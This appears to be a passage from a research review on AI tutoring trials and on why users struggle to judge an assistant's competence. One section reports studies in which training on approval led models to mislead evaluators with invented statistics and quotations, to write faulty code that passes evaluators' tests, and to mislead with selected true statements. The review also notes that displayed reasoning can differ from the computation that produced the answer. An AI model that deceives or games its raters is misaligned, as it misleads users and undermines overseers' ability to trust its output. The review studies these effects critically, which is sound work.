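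Tutor CoPilot therefore brought weaker tutors roughly level with better ones, for about $20 per tutor a year in computing costs. This eases the shortage by increasing the number of people who can tutor adequately, a route Karpathy leaves out of his argument. Some of Tutor CoPilot's suggestions were too advanced for the pupils, so tutors had to simplify them. The researchers did not set out to measure results on the state's end-of-year tests, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted.

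### In schools with too few teachers

The World Bank tested a free chatbot in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. De Simone and colleagues invited first-year pupils, usually about 15 years old, to an after-school English programme, and drew lots among the 52% who were interested. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in the school's computer lab. Two pupils shared each computer and talked to Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor, and walked around the room to keep pupils on task.

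After six weeks, the pupils who had won a place scored 0.31 SD higher than those who had missed out on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.23 SD higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. The exam result is the most impressive because the researchers did not design the exam around the programme.

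But the gains can't all be credited to the chatbot. The winners got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, and the losers got none. Isolating the chatbot's effect would require a comparison group that spent the same hours with the same teachers and a good workbook. De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full year of sessions would yield between 1.2 and 2.2 SD, a range that includes Bloom's figure. Their estimate assumes that later sessions would add as much per session as the first twelve did, which seems very unlikely.

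In a trial in Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI avoided the problem of extra hours by putting the AI into ordinary maths lessons (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026, *Teaching with Gemini*). They enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools and randomly chose half of the classes to use the AI, comparing classes of the same year in the same school. For eight weeks, these classes spent two of their four weekly maths periods with Guided Learning, a mode of Google's assistant Gemini that asks questions and avoids giving solutions. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups attended the same training, and an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

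In a typical lesson, the teacher explained the aim, pairs of pupils worked through the material with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. Pupils seem to have adapted to this. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of pupils' questions in the first week to 10% in the last.

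Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra schooling, which sounds like a much larger gain because pupils in poorer countries typically advance so little in a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance and did not control the tests.

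The gains went mainly to pupils who were already good at maths. The effect grew by 0.195 for each SD a pupil started above the average, which implies a gain of roughly 0.45 for a pupil one SD above average and only 0.06 for a pupil one SD below. De Simone and colleagues also found larger effects in Nigeria for pupils with better earlier results, although weaker pupils gained too. The same tendency appeared among Go professionals. This tendency weakens the bottleneck argument, because the children who most need a tutor are usually those who have fallen behind. The Taiwanese result shows the opposite tendency, which suggests that choosing easier problems for beginners may help them more than better conversation does.

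### Children who barely used the program

Two trials in American primary schools ran into a more basic difficulty. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied 355 children in two school districts, most of them from poor families, who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some children worked alone, and others worked in small groups with an after-school staff member or an older pupil, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

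Among the children left to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the program, although their schools had set aside time for it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the provider considered 30 minutes necessary. The children who used it tended to be the better readers.

Having a human there added about one minute of practice a week in the first district and four in the second, even though the helpers spent part of each session on conversation. The children read 71% to 80% more stories, but from such a low base that the programme gave them only 22 extra minutes of practice in total in one district and 98 in the other, and their reading scores did not improve.

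So few children used the program enough that these trials show very little about whether it teaches reading well. They do show that giving children a tutor doesn't ensure that they will work with it, and that a human tutor normally both teaches children and gets them to work. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the intended 12 hours. Those pupils were older, and the teacher had built the lesson around the program, so using it was part of the classwork.

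Getting pupils to use a tutor may still not be enough. In the largest American trial in Walker and colleagues' review, Oreopoulos and colleagues worked with 6,997 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 who were already practising maths on a computer. Those who also got an AI tutor, which gave hints and explanations, worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The AI helped only on one question of a kind they had practised, and only when the software made pupils give three correct answers in a row before moving on. This was a stricter test of the AI than the one in Nigeria, because the other pupils were also practising, with software that already told them whether they were right.

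### What the studies add up to

By October 2026 researchers had published 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, each pooling the results of many studies into one estimate, and all 39 reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious flaws among them, including impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the underlying experiments, in which nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI outscored students who had no study sessions. The comparison in the Nigerian trial is also uneven, though less so. A journal has retracted one of the meta-analyses, but the 14 that O'Neill audited have together been cited more than 3,000 times.

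O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. If journals seek favourable findings, a meta-analysis of the papers they publish will lean favourable too, however careful the calculations. He is now working on his own meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments, and its results so far are much less favourable.

At the start of 2026, the Harvard economist David Deming was sceptical about AI in education. He had found only a few good experiments, which showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. By November he had read 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and become more optimistic. Deming (2026), *The education of an AI skeptic*, classes 49 of them as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He thinks AI does harm when it does a student's thinking or writing for her, but can be an excellent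 tutor and critic once she has done her own thinking.

Deming considered whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. He could confirm that 14 of the studies had registered their plans before collecting data. Of these, 9 were positive, 3 mixed or null and 2 negative, almost the same proportions as in the full set. This is only slightly reassuring, because with 14 studies the true share of positive results could easily be 40% or 80%. He also counted only registered studies that had reported results, so both sets would omit any study that was registered but went unreported because its results were disappointing.

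A count of this kind also gives every study equal weight, although Walker and colleagues include experiments with 20, 22 and 24 participants alongside the trial with nearly 7,000. They instead set a standard and discarded studies that fell below it. Stanford's collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026, and only 52 of the papers they reviewed gave strong evidence of cause and effect. For the 32 newest of these, a language model did the first screening and at least two researchers checked each study included in the findings.

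They conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand something than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. AI tutors often did no better than a textbook or ordinary practice software. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and most of the rest involved college students. A few experiments found that gains lasted for three days to a week. Parents and education ministries care about whether gains last longer than that, but none of the 52 studies settles the question.

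Deming and the Stanford team agree more than their headlines suggest. A well-designed AI tutor can teach when a teacher organises the work and pupils do it. In the best trials under these conditions, the effect was around a quarter of a standard deviation over a couple of months. That is somewhat below the average for human tutoring, at a small fraction of the cost per child. But these results come from only a handful of places, and the discouraging findings come from ordinary American classrooms, where pupils already had other ways to practise. AI tutors may therefore be most valuable where pupils have few good alternatives.

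### Whether a teacher can protect the pupil

A pupil learning fractions cannot tell whether her tutor explains them correctly, because she does not yet understand fractions herself. She also cannot easily tell whether she is learning. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils in England, aged 14 and 15, study texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

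The obvious protection is a teacher who does know fractions. In the British trial, a tutor read every draft before it reached a pupil. Among 3,617 drafts, the tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But having a tutor read every message is only worthwhile if she can help more pupils than she could by writing the messages herself. The tutors thought she could, and 82% of them named helping several pupils at once as the most useful feature of LearnLM. The trial did not measure how many pupils one tutor could supervise before she began approving drafts without reading them properly.

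In Sierra Leone, pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, or roughly 4,700 for each class that used it, which was too many for any teacher to read. Teachers instead set the aims and opening questions, walked between the desks, and held a discussion at the end in which a pair that had picked up something false might say it aloud. These safeguards probably catch a mistake that many pupils share, but are less likely to catch one that only a single pair picked up.

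The arrangement also assumes that the teacher knows better than the program. Eedi's tutors did, but the bottleneck argument is strongest where qualified teachers are missing. In the focus groups in Sierra Leone, teachers consistently said that Gemini had expanded their knowledge and shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. That is a real benefit, since a teacher who understands fractions better will teach them better for years. But neither the teacher nor anyone else in the room could fully check Gemini on the points she was learning from it.

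In a one-semester trial in Türkiye with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, Sungu and colleagues gave teachers a chatbot for planning lessons, setting tests and similar work. The teachers used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had performed below the median, the group in which Tutor CoPilot had seemed most useful. Walker and colleagues point out that the two trials differed too much to say why their results differed. One plausible reason is that a tutor who passes on a bad suggestion in a live conversation sees the child's confusion within seconds, while a teacher may not discover that a worksheet is bad until she marks it.

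Exams give school pupils a protection that the shop owner lacks. The curriculum covers questions with well-established answers, which a program can learn from many textbooks, and an exam that the tutor did not write will show whether the class has learned them. Exams come late, and they are better at revealing a bad tutor than at revealing a single bad explanation, but a school that compared its classes each term would notice if a program was teaching them badly. So a pupil can reasonably depend on an AI tutor whose competence she can't judge, as long as a teacher who knows the subject directs the work and an independent test follows.

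America's two largest school districts decided in September 2026 not to rely on AI tutors for now. New York City banned pupils up to the eighth grade from using generative AI directly for one school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both districts had also blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, but began to ease those blocks within a year. This time, New York will let some older pupils try a few AI tools under an educator's supervision, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI (ABC News, 2026, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*).

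On the evidence from American schools, younger children will probably lose little by waiting a year. The children in the reading trials hardly used their tutor, and the large maths trial found no overall gain. But Los Angeles's moratorium applies to the district's own devices, and neither city can control what children do on a phone at home. Deming argues that unenforceable bans make it easy for students to use AI badly and hard to use it well. In the trials with the best results, a teacher or tutor either directed the work or had carefully prepared the program. A pupil who takes her fractions homework to an ordinary chatbot has neither kind of help. The shop owner has the same problem, but the pupil will at least be tested on fractions by the end of term.

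## Why users cannot tell how competent an assistant is

A pupil who needs a chatbot to add ¾ and ½ probably cannot check its answer, and the shop owner has the same difficulty with answers about her van. Since neither can judge the answer directly, they have to judge the assistant. Laypeople face a similar problem when they choose between experts, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman made well known.

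People are used to judging sources on subjects they don't understand. *Talking and Thinking with AI* (Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik, 2025) draws on the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who calls this ability "epistemic vigilance". We consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, whether her claim fits what we already know, and whether she seems honest. A web search allows some of this judgment because the user has to compare several sources, but a chatbot gives one complete answer without the debates and methods behind it. Experiments have tested several signs that users might rely on instead, and most proved to be poor guides.

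### Judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about small-business tax and gets 900 of them right. A novice accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones read almost as well. She accepts 855 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 90.5% of the answers she accepts are right, compared with 90% if she had accepted everything unread. An accountant also accepts 95% of the right answers, but only 20% of the wrong ones. That gives the accountant 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97.7% of the accepted answers are right.

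In general, if the assistant is right with probability p, and a user accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). When a and b are nearly equal they almost cancel out and leave p. The same two people would get these results from a worse or a better assistant:

| Assistant's answers that are right | Novice's accepted answers that are right | Accountant's accepted answers that are right |
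|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.4% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The novice does about as well as the assistant, whatever its competence, and reading the answers gives her almost no clue which row of the table describes her assistant. Her rejections are no more informative. In the example with 900 right answers, 45 of the 55 answers she rejects are right.

The example is invented, but real novices can judge AI answers about this badly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The graduates knew some of the science but mostly could not solve problems at that level. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. People who saw only the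 answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones.

Participants had also rated how well they knew each problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time. When they thought they might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it at all, they did so about 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This group had only about 25 people, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large.

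Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found much the same with multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Participants saw a model's answer with an explanation and then chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. Overriding the model made their results slightly worse, since they were right on 33% of those questions and the model was right on 39%.

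Doctors seem better protected in their own field. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. AI explanations made laypeople rely too much on the AI's advice, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

This obstacle does not apply to every question. Anyone can test a suggested fix for a printer by printing a page, and a pupil who can't solve an equation may still be able to put a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides match. In such cases, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The shop owner has no such quick test for a tax deduction.

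### One right answer is weak evidence about the next

If a colleague can do multivariable calculus, we assume she can also do the single-variable kind, and we are almost always right, because people learn that first. The assumption is riskier with a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The study collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 kinds of test.

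For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict many of them. People were more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These expectations matter because users rely on them to decide what to ask. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, but Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)). Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of the user's questions that x makes up, which depends on what the user thinks f can do. A model that answers more questions correctly will always do at least as well on a fixed benchmark, but it can do worse on this measure.

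They illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limit will ask it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. If she sees the second model do multivariable calculus, she may trust it with all her mathematics. If she then asks it equal numbers of questions about arithmetic and each kind of calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though it is the more capable model.

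Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by combining the models' answers with BERT's predictions of what people would expect. They scored each prediction b if the model's answer was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong, where b is the user's confidence that the answer is right. A larger α represents a user for whom mistakes matter more, and the user relies on the model only when her confidence is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user who needs to be 50% sure, but the worst (0.379) for one who needs to be 99% sure, where Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392.

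The reversal is small, and GPT-4 still led for users who need to be 90% sure. It is also based on simulated beliefs, each formed after a single answer, so it is weak evidence that stronger models are riskier to use. The individual failures are more instructive. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. It then failed to identify who had clearly done wrong, someone who stuck a knife in another person's heart or someone who took away his son's games as a punishment. A current assistant would get both questions right. But as failures become rarer, they become harder to anticipate, because a user who has seen fifty good answers has little reason to doubt the next one.

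Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for the mistake of taking success at one narrow task as a sign of broad competence. Their medical example is a program that detects pneumonia on chest scans, which a doctor might then trust with rarer diseases or with patients unlike those in its training data. They suggest that describing programs in human terms makes the mistake more tempting, because people with one ability often have others.

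### Length and displayed reasoning

Users can also judge an assistant by its answer. A long, well-organised explanation is a fairly good sign that a human writer knows the subject.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge from a language model's explanation whether its answer is correct. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. The researchers recorded them for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, showed people the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Across the main experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each.

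In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models had assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

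Participants were also too confident overall in the models' multiple-choice answers. This result is harder to interpret, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and only about half of the answers were right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would have seemed overconfident on these questions even if her general view of chatbots was sound. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the more convincing result, because it does not depend on how many answers were wrong.

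In another experiment the researchers varied the wording of the explanations, which were long, short, or a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted the long explanations most and the single sentences least. But the long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with single sentences. They responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, and their judgements were more accurate when the researchers looked only at cases where the expressed confidence matched the model's probability. People can therefore learn something about reliability from an explanation, though they learned little from the default ones.

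Many assistants now show some of their "reasoning". Before answering, the model produces intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which generally makes the answer more accurate. Users may see this text, a summary of it, or only a label such as "analysing". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence that the displayed steps can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In some documented cases, a model reached the right answer despite errors in its written steps, so it had probably used something the steps left out. The paper warns of a "false sense of transparency", especially where the stakes are high.

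Lack and colleagues want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking a model for its reasons at all. They argue that step-by-step text makes a program look like something that thinks, and that people defer to it once they also believe it thinks better than they do. In one study they cite, clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that the model must know something they didn't. They add that even a completely faithful explanation of how a model reached a wrong answer may not help anyone reject it. Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no new experiments.

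The experiments give a more mixed picture. In the study by Palod and colleagues, other groups saw the same kind of exam answers with various explanations:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

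In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. That doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but the rise of four percentage points for wrong answers could easily be chance, because each group judged only about 100 of them. Even with the full reasoning, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may call reasoning helpful partly because they already believe the answer, so this doesn't prove that persuasive reasoning misled them, but finding it helpful was clearly no sign that they were judging well.

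Displayed reasoning can help a great deal when the reader can follow it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. But they could not tell which format helped them most. They slightly preferred one that set out a plan before carrying it out, even though with it they found only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of the correct solutions.

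Lim and colleagues used problems with steps that an ordinary adult can check, such as a sum or a claim that contradicts the question, while Palod and colleagues used problems that most of their participants could not solve. This probably explains much of the difference between their results. The earlier obstacle applies here too, because displayed steps help people who know enough to check them. The shop owner could spot a mistake in the assistant's multiplication, but not a step that applies the wrong rule.

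One-sided advice may be the worst case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who heard from a single AI adviser became more confident but no more accurate, whereas hearing two sides argue did improve their accuracy. That fits the table above, where people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. Source passages can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with retrieved passages were more confident than those who had only AI explanations, including when they were wrong.

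### Whether language models have anything like beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to how language models generate text. They describe this process as a random walk from token to token, guided by probabilities learned from text. In their view, nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones, since the model draws both from the same distribution, and a larger model only estimates the probabilities better. A language model therefore forms no beliefs, and its answer is true when likely wording happens to match the facts. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it.

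The findings of Steyvers and colleagues count against the claim that nothing inside a model separates true answers from false ones, because the probability the model assigned was higher for the right answer three times out of four. For the short-answer questions, the researchers fed the model's own answer back to it and asked whether the answer was true. The probability of "true" separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. They also cite work that detects from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true.

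A signal that tracks the truth is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, whether or not it counts as a belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the signal is only statistical, because true statements tend to be more common in text and so more probable, but it would still be useful for that purpose. The random walk also describes only how the model selects each token, not how it computes the probabilities from the preceding text. That computation could include a representation of the situation under discussion.

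A source can be reliable without having beliefs, as a calculator is. The claims about users in "Epistemia" don't depend on the paper's claims about models, because people can also take fluent wording as a substitute for evaluation when they listen to a confident human.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward answers for convincing the raters, so the signs by which users judge an assistant's competence could become less reliable as training continues.

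*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one.

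After this training, evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task, and from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two versions of the story task. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

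Much of this evidence now looks unsound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that scored the model's arguments during training was not given the story either. The model could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with the full text, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, the other version of the story task, or the programming task, where the training had also cut off about a third of the problems.

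The original experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the model and the raters what they need. It may still illustrate what happens when developers can't do this. Neither the model nor the judge it learned from had the relevant facts, and the model became more persuasive but no more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in released products that learned from users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence from a model's language. After training on feedback, more than 80% of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with selected true statements). On a set of political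 questions, these increases were between about 4% and 10%. They show a change in style but don't establish that more of the answers were false.

### Misjudging one's own results

Users who can't judge an assistant's answers may also misjudge whether it speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

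These programmers were experts working on code they knew well, yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A programmer sees how quickly the AI writes code but not how long the same task would have taken her without it, so she has nothing to check her impression against.

The slowdown finding is out of date. With tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time programmers from the original group took by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the time newly recruited programmers took by 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most may be missing from the experiment. Some programmers report very large gains, but METR warns that such reports can be quite unreliable. AI may well now be speeding up the programmers who believed in 2025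 that it was, but their belief then was not evidence of a speedup.

People also misjudge the quality of their work with AI. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the American law-school admission test overestimated how well they had done. Lack and colleagues cite a study of medical diagnosis in which using AI left some people confident but inaccurate and others accurate but unsure. People who overrate their results will tend to overrate the assistant that helped produce them.

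### Whether users learn from experience

People who have never read a manual still learn what their machines can do. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. If the cycle always runs over, the owner soon adds ten minutes to the prediction. Someone who uses an assistant every day for months might likewise learn when to trust it. The experiments above gave people no chance to do so, because most participants judged a few dozen answers at most.

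For some uses, people can learn how competent an assistant is from its results. A programmer who runs the assistant's code finds out within seconds whether it crashes, and a cook finds out the same evening whether the recipe works. In both cases the results are quick, easy to see, and frequent. But users can still miss less visible faults, such as a security hole in a program that runs smoothly.

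A washing machine makes one kind of prediction, and its owner can check every one against the clock. The shop owner asks perhaps four tax questions a year. Even if an accountant checked every answer, the shop owner would need 29 right answers in a row to rule out, by the usual 5% standard, that the assistant was wrong one time in ten. That would take more than seven years, and her assistant will have changed many times by then. To rule out an error rate of one in a hundred, she would need about 300. These figures also assume that all the questions are equally hard, which is unlikely because the assistant's competence is uneven.

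Nobody checks most of the answers she gets, though, and missing feedback can mislead her more than slow feedback. Suppose a thousand shop owners each act on one answer, a hundred of the answers are wrong, and the tax office examines one return in fifty. About two of the hundred owners who got wrong answers will hear of their mistake, and the other 98 will count the answer as a success. Going by experience alone, the group would put the assistant's accuracy at 99.8% when it is really 90%.

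More use would not correct this, because users count each unnoticed mistake as a success. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that satisfactory answers gradually lead users to rely on an assistant too much. This could happen even if the answers were bad, as long as users had no reason to think so. Medical advice can likewise seem to have worked when the patient would have recovered anyway.

An accountant who checked a random sample of the thousand returns could estimate the error rate within weeks. In 200 returns, she would expect to find about 20 wrong answers, enough to show that the assistant is wrong roughly one time in ten. No shop owner could learn this from the few questions she asked.

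## Why people accept answers they have not checked

An accountant who examines a sample of tax returns finds mistakes because she is looking for them. When she has a client on the phone and an assistant's answer on her screen, she may not use the same knowledge of tax law to check it. Psychologists were studying this lapse long before chatbots and called it "automation bias", a term Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka made well known in 1996. In their terms, the accountant makes an error of commission if she copies a wrong deduction from her software, and an error of omission if she overlooks an allowance because the software showed no warning.

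The word "bias" suggests a failure of reason. But checking takes time, and skipping it can be a sensible decision.

### When checking is worth the effort

A person gains from checking an answer when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would find the mistake, L is the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L.

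Suppose a mistake costs $500, checking an answer takes $30 worth of the accountant's time, and she finds 80% of mistakes. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × $500 = $40, so she should check. If the assistant improves and is wrong only 3% of the time, a check is worth $12, so she should stop. With these figures, checking is worth her time only if the assistant is wrong more than 7.5% of the time.

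The better assistant therefore leads to more mistakes reaching the tax office. When she checked its answers, she missed a fifth of its mistakes, or two in every hundred answers. Now that she doesn't check, she misses all of them, or three in every hundred. She is still better off, because her average cost per answer, counting both her time and the mistakes, has fallen from $40 to $15.

The shop owner has a different reason not to check. She doesn't know the rules, so she might find only one mistake in ten. Her check would then be worth $5, even when the assistant is wrong 10% of the time.

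This reasoning can go wrong. People act on the error rate they believe in, which may be far too low if most mistakes go unnoticed. The person who skips the check may also not be the one who bears the loss. If the client bears most of the $500 loss and the accountant risks only $100 in lost business, a check is worth $8 to her, and she will skip it even though her client would want her to make it.

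### Making mistakes easier to see

If people do weigh effort against benefit, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

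The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares across. In mazes 50 squares across, which took much more work to solve alone, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to follow square by square. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

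These results fit the cost–benefit account well, but the participants were unusually well placed to notice the AI's errors. They had practised with it and seen it make mistakes, and anybody can see when a path goes through a wall.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They collected 29 published results on AI explanations. The explanation clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five, the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that it made the answer verifiable. Most of the other explanations showed which features had influenced the AI most. Someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend may learn that the program gave a lot of weight to his age, but she still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

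Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public, which makes it easier to find a rule that fits. The maze study is also one of their five successes, so the two papers are not entirely independent. Still, the rule explains why a quotation from a trusted source can help with a factual question while highlighted words in a film review don't help people judge the reviewer's mood. A passage from the tax office's website would help the shop owner only if she could tell that it applied to her van.

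### Following wrong answers to puzzles

People also accept wrong answers that they could easily check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Adding up the prices reveals the mistake, because a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat would cost $1.20 together.

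Participants could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

In the first experiment, 238 people had an assistant and 121 did not. Those with an assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

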